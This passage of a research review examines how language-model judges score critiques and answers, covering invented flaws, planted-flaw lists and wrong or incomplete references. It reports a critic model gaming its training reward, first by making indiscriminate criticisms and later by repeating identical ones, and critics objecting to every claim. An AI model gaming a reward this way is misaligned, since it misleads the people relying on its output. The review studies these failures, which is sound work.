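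On a separate test set, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the references. No other model in the main comparison exceeded 0.39, and several had correlations indistinguishable from zero. Averaged over all the models tested, the correlation was 0.23 for mathematics and code but only 0.03 for the five language tasks. Models were worse at scoring critiques than at scoring answers, where their average correlation was 0.36, which is a reason for caution when using studies of answer-judging as evidence about critique-judging.

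People in this study sorted the faults in model-written critiques into categories, one of which was invented flaws, where a critique treats correct content as an error. Missed errors and missing or poor suggestions were more common. GPT-4 with the reference usually gave lower scores to critiques with inaccurate content, including invented flaws. So the judge was responding to invented flaws, or at least to other weaknesses that tend to accompany them. But lower average scores don't show how often the judge accepted an invented flaw, because a critique with one invented flaw and three missed errors could score badly even if the judge believed the invention.

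Correlation would also not reveal that a judge is equally lenient towards every critique. If accepting invented flaws adds one point to every critique's score, the ranking and the correlation stay the same. Leniency lowers the correlation only when it raises some critiques' scores more than others.

Lan and colleagues also compared the scores with how well models revised their answers using the critiques. InternLM2-20B, an open model, solved 7% of mathematics and coding problems after critiques from Llama 2 70B, 10% after its own critiques and 51% after human-written ones. The critiques' scores followed the same order. On average, the models tested solved 44% of problems with human critiques, 14% with no critique and 13% with their own. Invented flaws could be one reason why self-critique did not help on these tasks, but missed errors would have the same effect. Revision is also an imperfect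 test of whether a critique is accurate, since a model may ignore a false claim, and a critique that gives away the right answer will help whatever else it contains.

### Newer judges

All the judges in these two studies are from 2024 or earlier. *MM-CRITIC* uses a similar design with newer models, on questions that combine images and text. GPT-4o, with access to the correct answer, wrote the reference critiques, which again count as 8 out of 10. GPT-4.1 then scored critiques from 18 models. To support the reliability of this scoring, the paper offers worked examples, the finding that larger models score higher, and a comparison with other judges. It does not compare GPT-4.1's scores with human scores of the same critiques, so it adds no new evidence on how well model judges agree with people.

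The researchers took five critics and replaced GPT-4o's references with ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the critics' ranking stayed the same. When they also replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, only two neighbouring critics changed places. The scores were less stable. With the same references, GPT-4o's critiques averaged 8.0 under GPT-4.1 and 6.7 under Claude. The stable ranking makes it less likely that the results reflect one judge's quirks, but Kohli's results with nine judges showed that models often make the same mistakes.

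MM-CRITIC has one measure that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion of the prose. Each critic had to say whether the answer under review was correct, and the researchers compared these verdicts with labels that GPT-4o had produced from the known answers. o4-mini's verdicts were the most accurate, at 90%, but its critiques came fourth in GPT-4.1's scoring. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost as accurate as the 72-billion one (82.9% against 83.4%), but its critiques scored higher (8.2 against 6.9). The researchers attribute the smaller model's lead to its longer critiques. Lan and colleagues had found no sign of a preference for length when GPT-4 judged with their concise, human-revised references, so the style of the reference may matter.

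One worked example shows that a judge can give a critique a high score with little checking. The answer under review blames an import statement for the failure of a short Python program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's critique objects that the program runs and only produces the wrong format, while GPT-4o's reference critique says it fails on line 4. The question quotes the program's output, which supports Claude. GPT-4.1 gave Claude's critique a 9, which is reasonable, but explained that both critiques broadly covered the necessary points. It missed that they disagreed about whether the code runs. Experiments with deliberately swapped references test this weakness more directly.

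*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026), studies how to train models that read two answers, criticise both and choose the better one. Training usually rewards only the choice, and with two options a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these mismatches are true but minor complaints, so the figures don't measure how often the models invent flaws.

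Wang and colleagues needed an automatic way to recognise good critiques so that they could reward them. They labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tried three approaches. In one, a model judged the critique directly from the question and the answers. In the other two, a model extracted points from the critique and from a human-written critique of the same answers, then measured how much the points overlapped, using either all of them or only the main ones, without nitpicks. The table compares direct judging with F1 over the main points, the measure they chose for training.

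| Model doing the scoring | Right when judging directly | Right when comparing with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 (73%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 (49%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 (27%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |

The sample was only 49 critiques, but the comparison was better for all three models, and the gap for GPT-5 mini is hard to attribute to chance. Part of the advantage may come from the labels, because each example included the human critique and the labellers may have favoured whatever agreed with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini date from 2025, and current models may judge better without help.

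GPT-4o mini did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it accepted nearly every critique. If it accepted all 49, then 13 were correct and 36 were flawed, and a judge that rejected every critique would have been right 36 times, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro judging directly. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

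None of the four studies gives the judge's error rate on false claims separately.

| Study | What people assessed | Are correct answers among the items? |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Truth and coverage of each statement | No |
| Lan and colleagues | Overall quality of each critique | Yes, but the main results do not separate them |
| MM-CRITIC | No human scores to compare with the judge's | Yes, according to GPT-4o's labels |
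| Wang and colleagues | Whether each of 49 critiques was correct | Not identified |

The data from Lan and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. Their public dataset includes correct answers, critiques from four models and human scores, so other researchers could check whether judges overrate critiques of correct answers more than critiques of flawed ones. To measure *f*, they would still have to label the individual claims.

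### When critics learn from the score

Agreement on a fixed set of critiques may not last once a critic trains against the judge. The most accurate method that Wang and colleagues tried was recall, the share of the points in the human critique that the model's critique also made. With Gemini 2.5 Pro matching the points, it was right on 46 of the 49 critiques. But when they used recall as a training reward, the model learned to make too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Recall doesn't penalise points the human critique didn't make, so it favoured an indiscriminate critic, as it favours critic B in the earlier arithmetic.

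Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which lowers the score for points that don't match the human critique. This discourages invented flaws, but it also penalises true criticisms that the human didn't make. Late in training, the model exploited the scoring in another way, by repeating identical criticisms, so they told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

With F1, rewarding the critique as well as the choice improved accuracy. Removing the critique reward from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The benchmarks test whether the model prefers the right answer, so the gain doesn't show that its individual criticisms became more truthful.

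## Judges given the list of planted flaws

Wang and colleagues scored critiques against a human critique, so a true criticism counted against the critic if the human had not made it. Nobody knows how many flaws a human critique leaves out. An experimenter who plants flaws knows at least those flaws and can list them for the judge. For the mean function, the list has one entry: the last line divides by `len(xs) - 1` and should divide by `len(xs)`.

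A judge given the list of planted flaws has to decide whether a claim describes a listed flaw, rather than whether the claim is true. Without the flaw list, the judge has to decide whether the function alters the caller's list, which means working out what `sum` and `len` do to their arguments. If the planted flaw is known to be a wrong divisor, the judge only has to notice that a claim about altering the input doesn't describe it. This takes reading comprehension but no programming, and it is no harder for a program of a thousand lines.

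The two questions have the same answer only if the list is complete and the judge matches claims to it correctly.

### Raters who saw the bug description

People also find it easier to judge whether a critique catches a known bug. The CriticGPT raters agreed more often about this than about anything else in a critique. McAleese and colleagues gave them a description of the bug and showed them four anonymous critiques of the same program side by side. Raters scored fake problems on a separate scale, so they could give a critique full marks for catching the known bug and still record that it had invented another.

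One reason for planting bugs at all was to help the raters. McAleese and colleagues expected that people would struggle to check obscure claims about unmodified code, and to notice what a critique had missed. They tested this by taking pairs of critiques that two people had both rated and checking whether the two preferred the same one. Raters often disagreed about critiques of low-rated code from ordinary ChatGPT use. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description. (The agreement rates appear only in a plot, without numbers.)

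The description may not explain the whole difference, because inserted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones, which could make the better critique more obvious. This difference in severity doesn't affect the raters' closer agreement about the known bug, because that comparison uses only code with inserted bugs.

Disagreement among raters also seems to have affected training. Critics trained only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code did much worse in automated tests, on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings produced a worse reward model, the model that scores critiques during training.

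### One matching passage is enough

In *FLAWS*, models do nearly all the work that contractors did for CriticGPT. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 read recent machine-learning papers, extracted the main claims and rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. The researchers discarded errors that were too easy to spot, which left 713 paper-error pairs. The model that inserted each error also collected the other passages that the change had made wrong, and all these passages together serve as the flaw list.

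A critic reads the altered paper and returns up to ten passages, with the most serious problem first. The error counts as found if any of them matches a listed passage, either because a word-by-word comparison finds enough overlap or because the model that inserted the error judges the passages to be the same.

A critic gets credit for finding a planted flaw if at least one of the passages it returns matches. In one example, Gemini altered a paper about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. It changed a formula so that a bid adds 0.1 to a reviewer's score for a paper instead of doubling it. Grok 4 returned seven passages, and the sixth contained the altered formula. The word comparison accepted this passage and the model judge wrongly rejected it, but acceptance by either method is enough. Grok was not penalized for the other six passages, which covered matters such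 as how the researchers had built their datasets.

Because the method only compares passages, it also ignores the critic's objections to them. A critic that quoted the altered formula but only criticized its notation would succeed. The list also includes the sentence stating the headline result, that colluders could secure up to 30% of the papers they wanted, because the altered formula undermines it. A critic that quoted that sentence and objected to it for an unrelated reason would succeed too.

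The automatic method is fairly accurate at judging whether passages match. Pairs of annotators assessed 285 critiques and disagreed on 32. Of the other 253, the method credited 62 of the 63 critiques that had found the error and 6 of the 190 that had not. Leaving out the disputed critiques probably overstates its accuracy, since those are likely to be the hardest. The method was less accurate in an earlier pilot with 190 critiques. The reported precision and recall imply that it credited 38 of 42 successful critiques and 18 of 148 unsuccessful ones, a false-match rate of 12% compared with 3% in the later test.

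Even the higher rate doesn't change the results much. GPT-5, the best critic, found the error in 39.1% of papers. The earlier correction formula lowers this to about 38% with the later test's error rates and 34% with the pilot's. But GPT-5 returned more passages than most critics, so its false-match rate may be above average.

### Matching a description instead of a passage

Critics usually describe a flaw in their own words, so the judge has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same flaw. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested this with 2,269 code reviews from GitHub. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, uses defects that a model extracted from human reviewers' comments over several rounds of review, rather than planted flaws. Developers checked the resulting list.

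Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of using a judge. A "hit judge" decides whether a comment identifies a particular listed defect. In the other method, the judge reads the code and the comment, then gives a free quality score. Four senior developers labelled a sample of comments for hits, and the researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

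| Judge model | Hit judge | Free quality score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The hit judge did better with all three models, but the comparison favoured it. The developers labelled hits, which is also the hit judge's task, while the other judge rated usefulness, relevance and clarity. The table therefore shows that a quality score is a poor substitute for counting hits, but not that model judges are better at matching than at assessing quality.

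Agreement of 0.67 to 0.73 is good but still allows many errors. The figure for *FLAWS* was 0.93, but it uses a different statistic and excludes the disputed cases. Some of the gap is probably real, because recognising a quotation is easier than recognising a paraphrase.

A comment can also match a listed defect and still be false. The lists in MCR-Bench include defects that the programmer has since fixed, and the critic must say whether each defect is new, open, resolved or reopened. When critics identified a defect but got its state wrong, the most common mistake, at 38%, was to call a resolved defect new. The hit judge credits the match, and only a separate measure counts the false statement about the current code.

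### Right flaw, wrong flaw, no flaw

With a flaw list, a judge can also tell a critic that found the flaw from one that objects to everything and so reaches the right verdict on every flawed item. Recchia and colleagues point out that most experiments on overseeing models measure only whether a judge reaches the right verdict on a solution, not whether it identifies the actual flaw. If the judge misses the flaw, they argue, there is less reason to expect the oversight method to work on other problems.

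Pradhan and Goley (2026) found six critics of this kind in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a study carried out at Amazon that is mainly about how models weigh conflicting sources. They first asked each model to review single claims, some of them backed by impossible statistics. One claim about customer retention, from a sample of 2,400, had a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should have been more than fifty times wider. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the 100% criticism rate on flawed claims did not show whether the models had detected the flaws.

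Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each review with a description of the real flaw and labeled it as identifying that flaw, raising only wrong ones, or raising none. The labels made a large difference for a marketing claim with a p-value lower than its statistical test could produce. GPT-5.4 identified that problem in 23% of its reviews, more than any other model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A grader that checked only whether a review contained criticism would have given both models full marks.

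To validate the judge, one author labelled 100 reviews using the same definitions and flaw descriptions, without seeing the judge's labels. The author and the judge agreed on 95 reviews, for an unweighted kappa of 0.90.

| | Author: right flaw | Author: wrong flaw | Author: no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: right flaw** | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| **Judge: wrong flaw** | 5 | 56 | 0 |
| **Judge: no flaw** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

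In all five disagreements the judge was stricter than the author, so the reported identification rates are, if anything, slightly low. The judge credited none of the 56 reviews that the author considered wrong, but few of these were reviews in which a model criticised a flawed claim for the wrong reason, which is where a false match is most likely. Three of the six versions of the claims had no planted flaw, so if the six were equally common in the sample, about 50 of the 56 reviews had no flaw to match. The remaining six or so are too few to show that the judge rarely accepts a wrong criticism of a flawed claim. The validation also couldn't test the "no flaw" label, since neither the judge nor the author used it.

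Labelling whole reviews can also hide invented flaws. Under Pradhan and Goley's definitions, a review that names the right flaw and invents three others apparently still counts as a correct detection. Scoring each claim in a critique separately avoids this.

### How close does a match have to be?

Claim 2 in the running example is that the mean function fails on a list with one element. The flaw list includes the function's wrong divisor but not its failure on one-element lists. A strict judge will call the claim unlisted, even though it is true. A more lenient judge will work out that the wrong divisor causes the failure and accept the claim.

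The lenient judge is right about claim precision, which measures whether claims are true, but it is less clearly right about flaw recall. If claim 2 were the critic's only claim, the programmer would learn about a symptom but not the flaw that causes it. They might add a line that returns `xs[0]` for a one-element list, which would stop the crash, but the function would still return 6 for [2, 4, 6].

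Lenient judges also accept false claims. Claim 3, that the function crashes on an empty list, resembles claim 2 because both involve dividing by zero on a very short list. A judge that accepts anything resembling an effect of the wrong divisor could easily credit both. The vaguest claim, "this function returns wrong results", follows from almost any planted flaw, and a critic could write it without reading the code.

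If unlisted claims count as false, the measured precision of the four-claim critique depends on how strictly the judge matches claims to the listed flaws. It is 1/4 if the judge requires a claim to name the cause, 2/4 (the true value) if it also accepts true consequences, and 3/4 if it accepts the empty-list claim as well.

A fuller list entry would help. It could give the cause, the known symptoms, some inputs that trigger them, and perhaps a near miss that should not count, such as the empty list. *FLAWS* does something similar by listing every passage an error affects, but a longer list is easier to match by accident. The judge could also label a claim as describing the cause, only a consequence, or neither, so that the experimenter can decide later which to credit.

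When two claims match the same entry, as claims 1 and 2 do, they should count as one flaw in the recall score. Otherwise a critic can raise its score by repeating itself, as Wang and colleagues' model learned to do.

### More claims, more chances to match

Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of matching a listed flaw by luck, because it happens to mention the right line or uses similar words. If *c* is this chance and a critique contains *n* false claims, the probability of at least one lucky match is

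*1 − (1 − c)ⁿ*

This assumes that the matches are independent. Ten false claims give a 40% chance of undeserved success, and twenty give 64%.

These lucky matches can put the wrong critic ahead. Imagine a careful critic that finds the seeded flaw in 30% of items and makes two false claims about each, and a prolific one that finds it in 20% and makes ten. If *r* is the true rate of finding the flaw, the measured rate is

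*r + (1 − r)[1 − (1 − c)ⁿ]*

At *c* = 5%, the careful critic scores 37% and the prolific one 52%. The careful critic scores higher only if *c* is below about 1.7%.

The *FLAWS* validation gives a rough idea of whether real matching is that reliable. Critics returned about six passages per critique on average, so a false-match rate of 3% per critique means about 0.5% per passage. The pilot's 12% rate would mean about 2% per passage if those critiques were of similar length. The first estimate is well below the threshold in this example, and the second is slightly above it.

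Making more claims is not just a way to exploit the scoring. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and that the models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. The *FLAWS* results have a similar pattern:

| Critic | Average number of passages | Error found in first passage | In first three | In first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
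| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Grok and DeepSeek found the same share of errors with their first three passages. DeepSeek's lead of almost 12 points in the ten-passage score comes entirely from later passages, by which time Grok had usually stopped. That score doesn't count the effort readers waste. A reader with time to check only one passage per paper would prefer Grok, though someone with time for ten might well prefer DeepSeek.

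*FLAWS* limits the problem by allowing at most ten passages, restricting their length and reporting results at several cut-offs. An experimenter could also measure *c* directly by having critics review the original items and matching their claims against the lists of flaws planted in the altered versions. The originals don't contain those flaws, so every match would be accidental.

### What to do with unlisted claims

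A claim that matches nothing on the list may still describe a real flaw. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human annotator had rated "flawless". Where it flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. Some of the difference could come from reviewers believing invented flaws, and the answers CriticGPT flagged were also more likely to have problems. Still, an empty list is weak evidence that an item has no flaws, unless someone has checked the item carefully.

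The simplest rule is to ignore unlisted claims, as *FLAWS* does. An invented flaw and a real but unlisted one are then treated alike, because each gets no credit and takes up one of the critic's ten places. Since real flaws could go uncredited, the researchers chose papers that a leading conference had accepted, which were less likely to contain other serious errors. A critic that trains on planted flaws may also stop looking for anything else. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs.

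Zheng and colleagues follow the opposite rule when they calculate precision, counting every unlisted claim as false. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best recall of the models they tested, at 63%, but a precision of only 58%. Programmers sorted the critics' false positives by cause. About 33% came from losing track of which defects the programmer had already fixed, and 28% were suggestions or speculation presented as defects. None of the named causes covers a genuine defect that the original reviewers had overlooked, so any such comment would have had to go under "other", which made up 5%, or into a category where it didn't belong.

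The remaining option is to check unlisted claims against the item, as the CriticGPT raters did when they looked for fake problems. The judge then has to decide whether each claimed flaw is real, which is the harder question the list was supposed to avoid.

Critics A and B from the earlier arithmetic show how much the choice matters. A made four claims and B made ten, and each made three true ones. Suppose the list has two flaws and both critics found them, which leaves each with one true claim that is not on the list. Suppose also that critic C found the same two flaws and made eight other claims, seven of them true, that the judge matches claims to the list perfectly, and that the separate checker accepts 90% of true claims.

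| Rule for unlisted claims | A (4 claims, 3 true) | B (10 claims, 3 true) | C (10 claims, 9 true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True precision* | *0.75* | *0.30* | *0.90* |
| Ignore them and score recall | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Count them as false | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Check them, accepting 10% of false claims | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Check them, accepting 80% of false claims | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

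Ignoring unlisted claims makes the three critics look equally good. Counting them as false gives C, the best critic, the same score as B, the worst. Checking them works well if the checker is strict. With the credulous checker, A scores slightly higher than C, and B is close behind both. B's score is even a little higher than the 0.83 it got from the credulous judge without a list. A judge can use the list to confirm that a claim is true, but not to show that an unlisted claim is false.

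The best rule therefore depends on how complete the list is and how good the checker is. Penalising unlisted claims is reasonable for short programs that several people have examined, but much less so for a long scientific paper. If experimenters report matched, confirmed, rejected and undecided claims separately, readers can apply a different rule. Experimenters can also add confirmed flaws to the list so later critics get credit for finding them.

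A flawless control has an empty list, and the three rules treat it differently. If unlisted claims don't count, a critic can't gain or lose marks on a control, however many flaws it invents. If they count as false, no judge is needed, because every claim about a control is counted as false. Under this rule, the six models that Pradhan and Goley tested would have lost marks on every valid claim.

When a checker examines the claims, the control measures how often it accepts false ones, but only if the checker doesn't know that the list of flaws is empty. A checker that knows the item has no flaws can reject every claim without reading the item, so its perfect score wouldn't show how it treats unlisted claims about flawed items.

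## Judges given a wrong or incomplete reference

A flaw list helps only if the judge uses it. When the list is correct, the scores don't show whether it does, because a judge that ignores the list but finds the flaws itself gives the same verdicts as one that follows the list. Their verdicts differ only when the list is wrong or incomplete, so researchers have deliberately given judges references with errors or omissions. Those judges were checking answers and citations, not critiques.

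### References that contradict what the judge knows

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models wrong reference answers to grade against. The questions came from NQ-Open (general questions), PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). Each question had two references, the original and a wrong replacement, and two sentence-length answers, one agreeing with each reference. In one SciQ item, about what makes up Iceland, the reference changes from "volcanoes" to "glaciers".

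Pairing the two references with the two answers gives four cases. The judges had to grade by the reference, so when the reference is "glaciers", the answer "glaciers" should pass and "volcanoes" should fail. For a *random swap*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues used the answer to another question in the same set, such as one person's name in place of another's. For a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which the researchers kept only if all thirteen judges considered it wrong.

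These are some of the results for random swaps on SciQ:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts answers that match the swapped reference | Accepts answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
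| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

(The last two figures for the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B imply an accuracy of 84.5%, slightly below the reported one.)

A judge that followed the swapped reference would have 100% and 0% in the last two columns, and one that ignored it and relied on its own knowledge would have 0% and 100%. GPT-4o instead rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer, and scored close to 50% because half of the answers should have been rejected. Apparently it accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and the model's own knowledge, which no answer could do here. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to ignoring the reference, while the small reasoning model accepted most answers that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge.

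The accuracy gap between original and swapped references was usually largest on SciQ. For GPT-4o, it was 48.7 points on SciQ and 27.1 on PopQA. Plausible swaps reduced the SciQ gap to 22.0 points, and mistakes in real reference answers are presumably more like plausible swaps than like random names.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models get larger. The Qwen models not trained to reason fit this conclusion on NQ-Open, where the smallest in each family had the narrowest gap. But with random swaps on the same question set, the larger of the two reasoning models lost 7.2 points and the smaller lost 14.6. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any combination of question set and swap type, which is hard to call a serious failure. Newer judges may override references much less often.

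### Tracing the failure to the judge's beliefs

A judge might fail with a swapped reference because it misunderstands the task. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues found questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism". On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow a swapped reference when they agreed with it.

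This test is less decisive than it looks. On these questions the original reference contradicts the judge, so a judge that always preferred its own answer should have done worse with the original reference than with the swapped one. The near-zero gap suggests that the judges had low confidence in these answers, which is plausible for questions they had probably got wrong.

Other results also suggest that the strength of a judge's belief matters. Swapping in one of the 50 best-known people in PopQA, ranked by Wikipedia views, caused a larger gap than using one of the 50 least-known. A judge probably has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to be confident that he did not play the Elephant Man. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

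GPT-4o's written reasoning supports the same explanation. Lee, Hwang and colleagues read 50 cases in which asking GPT-4o to reason step by step changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one. In all 50, it explicitly put its own knowledge above the reference. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the reference because the enemy should be Shere Khan.

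They also tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
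| Majority vote over reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The "use only the reference" prompt warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. This narrowed the gap on every set but did not close it on any. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps but widened the gap for random swaps on three of the four sets. Reasoning seems to give GPT-4o more opportunity to detect that a reference is absurd. Yet the Qwen models trained to reason followed swapped references much better than the versions without that training, so the effect of a reasoning prompt on GPT-4o may not carry over to them.

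Judges rarely have reason to override a correct reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a paper on ambiguous questions, checked 30 reference-based verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand and found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was correct under another reading of the question.

### A record with entries missing

A flaw list is more likely to omit a flaw than to contradict something the judge knows. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests omissions with a record of which RFCs (internet standards documents) have replaced others. The RFC publisher's index lists every replacement.

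The researchers took 48 cases from the index in which one document replaced another. For each case, they asked which document specified a topic on a given date, and wrote an answer that cited the old document for a date after its replacement. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. It had to infer the replacement unless it also received a line from the record.

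When the line was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have done as well, so this result shows almost nothing about the judges. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record. For those 24 citations, the line listed the old document as still in force, although the judges had the same texts as before.

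The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught, with no record and with the damaged record presented in four ways.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
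| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A judge that believes the line "in force" has been misinformed, because the line is false. But catches stayed far below the text-only level even with the line "no replacement recorded", which is true. An incomplete flaw list is like this second line, since it contains no false statement about the flaws it omits.

When the researchers removed a different random half of the record, every judge again caught fewer outdated citations than it had from the texts alone. The two halves overlapped, so the result rests on 36 distinct replacements. No judge that missed a replacement without the "in force" line caught it with the line. The drop is therefore well supported for these judges, but the comparison between them is weaker. In a pilot with different gaps in the record, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 outdated citations it had caught from the texts alone.

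The judges missed 77 outdated citations in the "in force" condition and raised no objection to 75 of them. This may have been because the reply format offered no way to report a conflict between the record and the texts. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 gaps, and the other judges used it for three or fewer. Gemini could therefore often recognise the conflict, but had not mentioned it when the format gave it no place to.

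### What a warning restores

Labelling the record as unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. The gains were statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but Claude had lost only eight catches, so its gains were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 *decoys*, which are correct answers citing an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 decoys outdated, Gemini 6 and Claude 9. With the "in force" line, GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged none and Claude flagged 4. With the warning, the counts rose to 8 for GPT-5.5, 6 for Gemini and 7 for Claude.

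The record was right about every decoy, so a judge weighing it against the texts had no reason to flag more of them. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the texts again and repeat their earlier mistakes. It is still worth using in evaluation if omissions are common. For Gemini, the share of gaps it caught minus the share of decoys it flagged was 0.83 from the texts alone, 0.04 with the silent record and 0.79 with the warning.

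### Objecting for the right reason

These counts depend on a strict scoring rule. The judge had to choose a reason for each objection from a list, and the researchers counted a catch only if the judge named the cited document and said that a newer one had replaced it. An objection to the content of an outdated citation did not count.

The rule had little effect on how much the three hosted judges caught when they had both texts, but a large effect when they had less evidence. In the pilot, Gemini judged 24 outdated answers, seeing only the citation for each. It objected to all 24 but gave the right reason for only 11.

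When given both texts, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 correct answers, which cited the current document, but never because it thought that document was out of date. Counting every objection would have given it a false-alarm rate of 46% for a mistake it did not make. The researchers suspect that their question format prompted these objections, since each question used the old document's title.

Giving the right reason is also not enough if the judge gives it for everything. *Date controls* test for this by asking about the same citation at an earlier date, before the replacement existed. The pilot judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as the stronger models, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls. It was evidently objecting to old documents without comparing dates. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the false alarms from 43 to 5.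 The critics that objected to every business claim, valid or not, had the same fault, which date controls and flawless controls both reveal.

A judge can also give the right reason on weak grounds. From the texts alone, the judges caught between 29 and 33 of the 33 replacements where the old and new documents had nearly identical titles, but between 2 and 13 of the 15 where the titles differed. Every decoy they flagged had a nearly identical title. They may have treated resemblance as evidence of replacement, which often works for these documents but would work less well for others, such as contract amendments.

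### Overriding one reference and deferring to another

The swapped-reference judges often refused to follow a reference, while the document judges followed a record against the evidence in front of them. One possible explanation is that judges override a reference that contradicts something they know firmly, but defer to one that leaves out something they would have to infer. A judge already knows that Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy, but it has to compare two abstracts to find a missing replacement, and the record seems to make that comparison unnecessary.

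Neither study tests this interpretation directly, but the results for popular people and unchanging facts fit it well. So do those for Qwen 2.5 32B, the only model in both studies. Random swaps on SciQ cut its accuracy from 95.0% to 45.7%, yet in the document pilot the "in force" line cut its catches on 24 gaps from 22 to 9. Those catches are weak evidence, though, because it objected to nearly every old citation. The four main document judges were not in the swapped-reference experiments, and the newest judge in those experiments, GPT-5, hardly ever overrode the reference. Perhaps newer models rely more on supplied material. Another possible explanation is that the random swaps were often absurd, while a missing entry looks normal. Testing several newer judges on both kinds of damage could separate these explanations.

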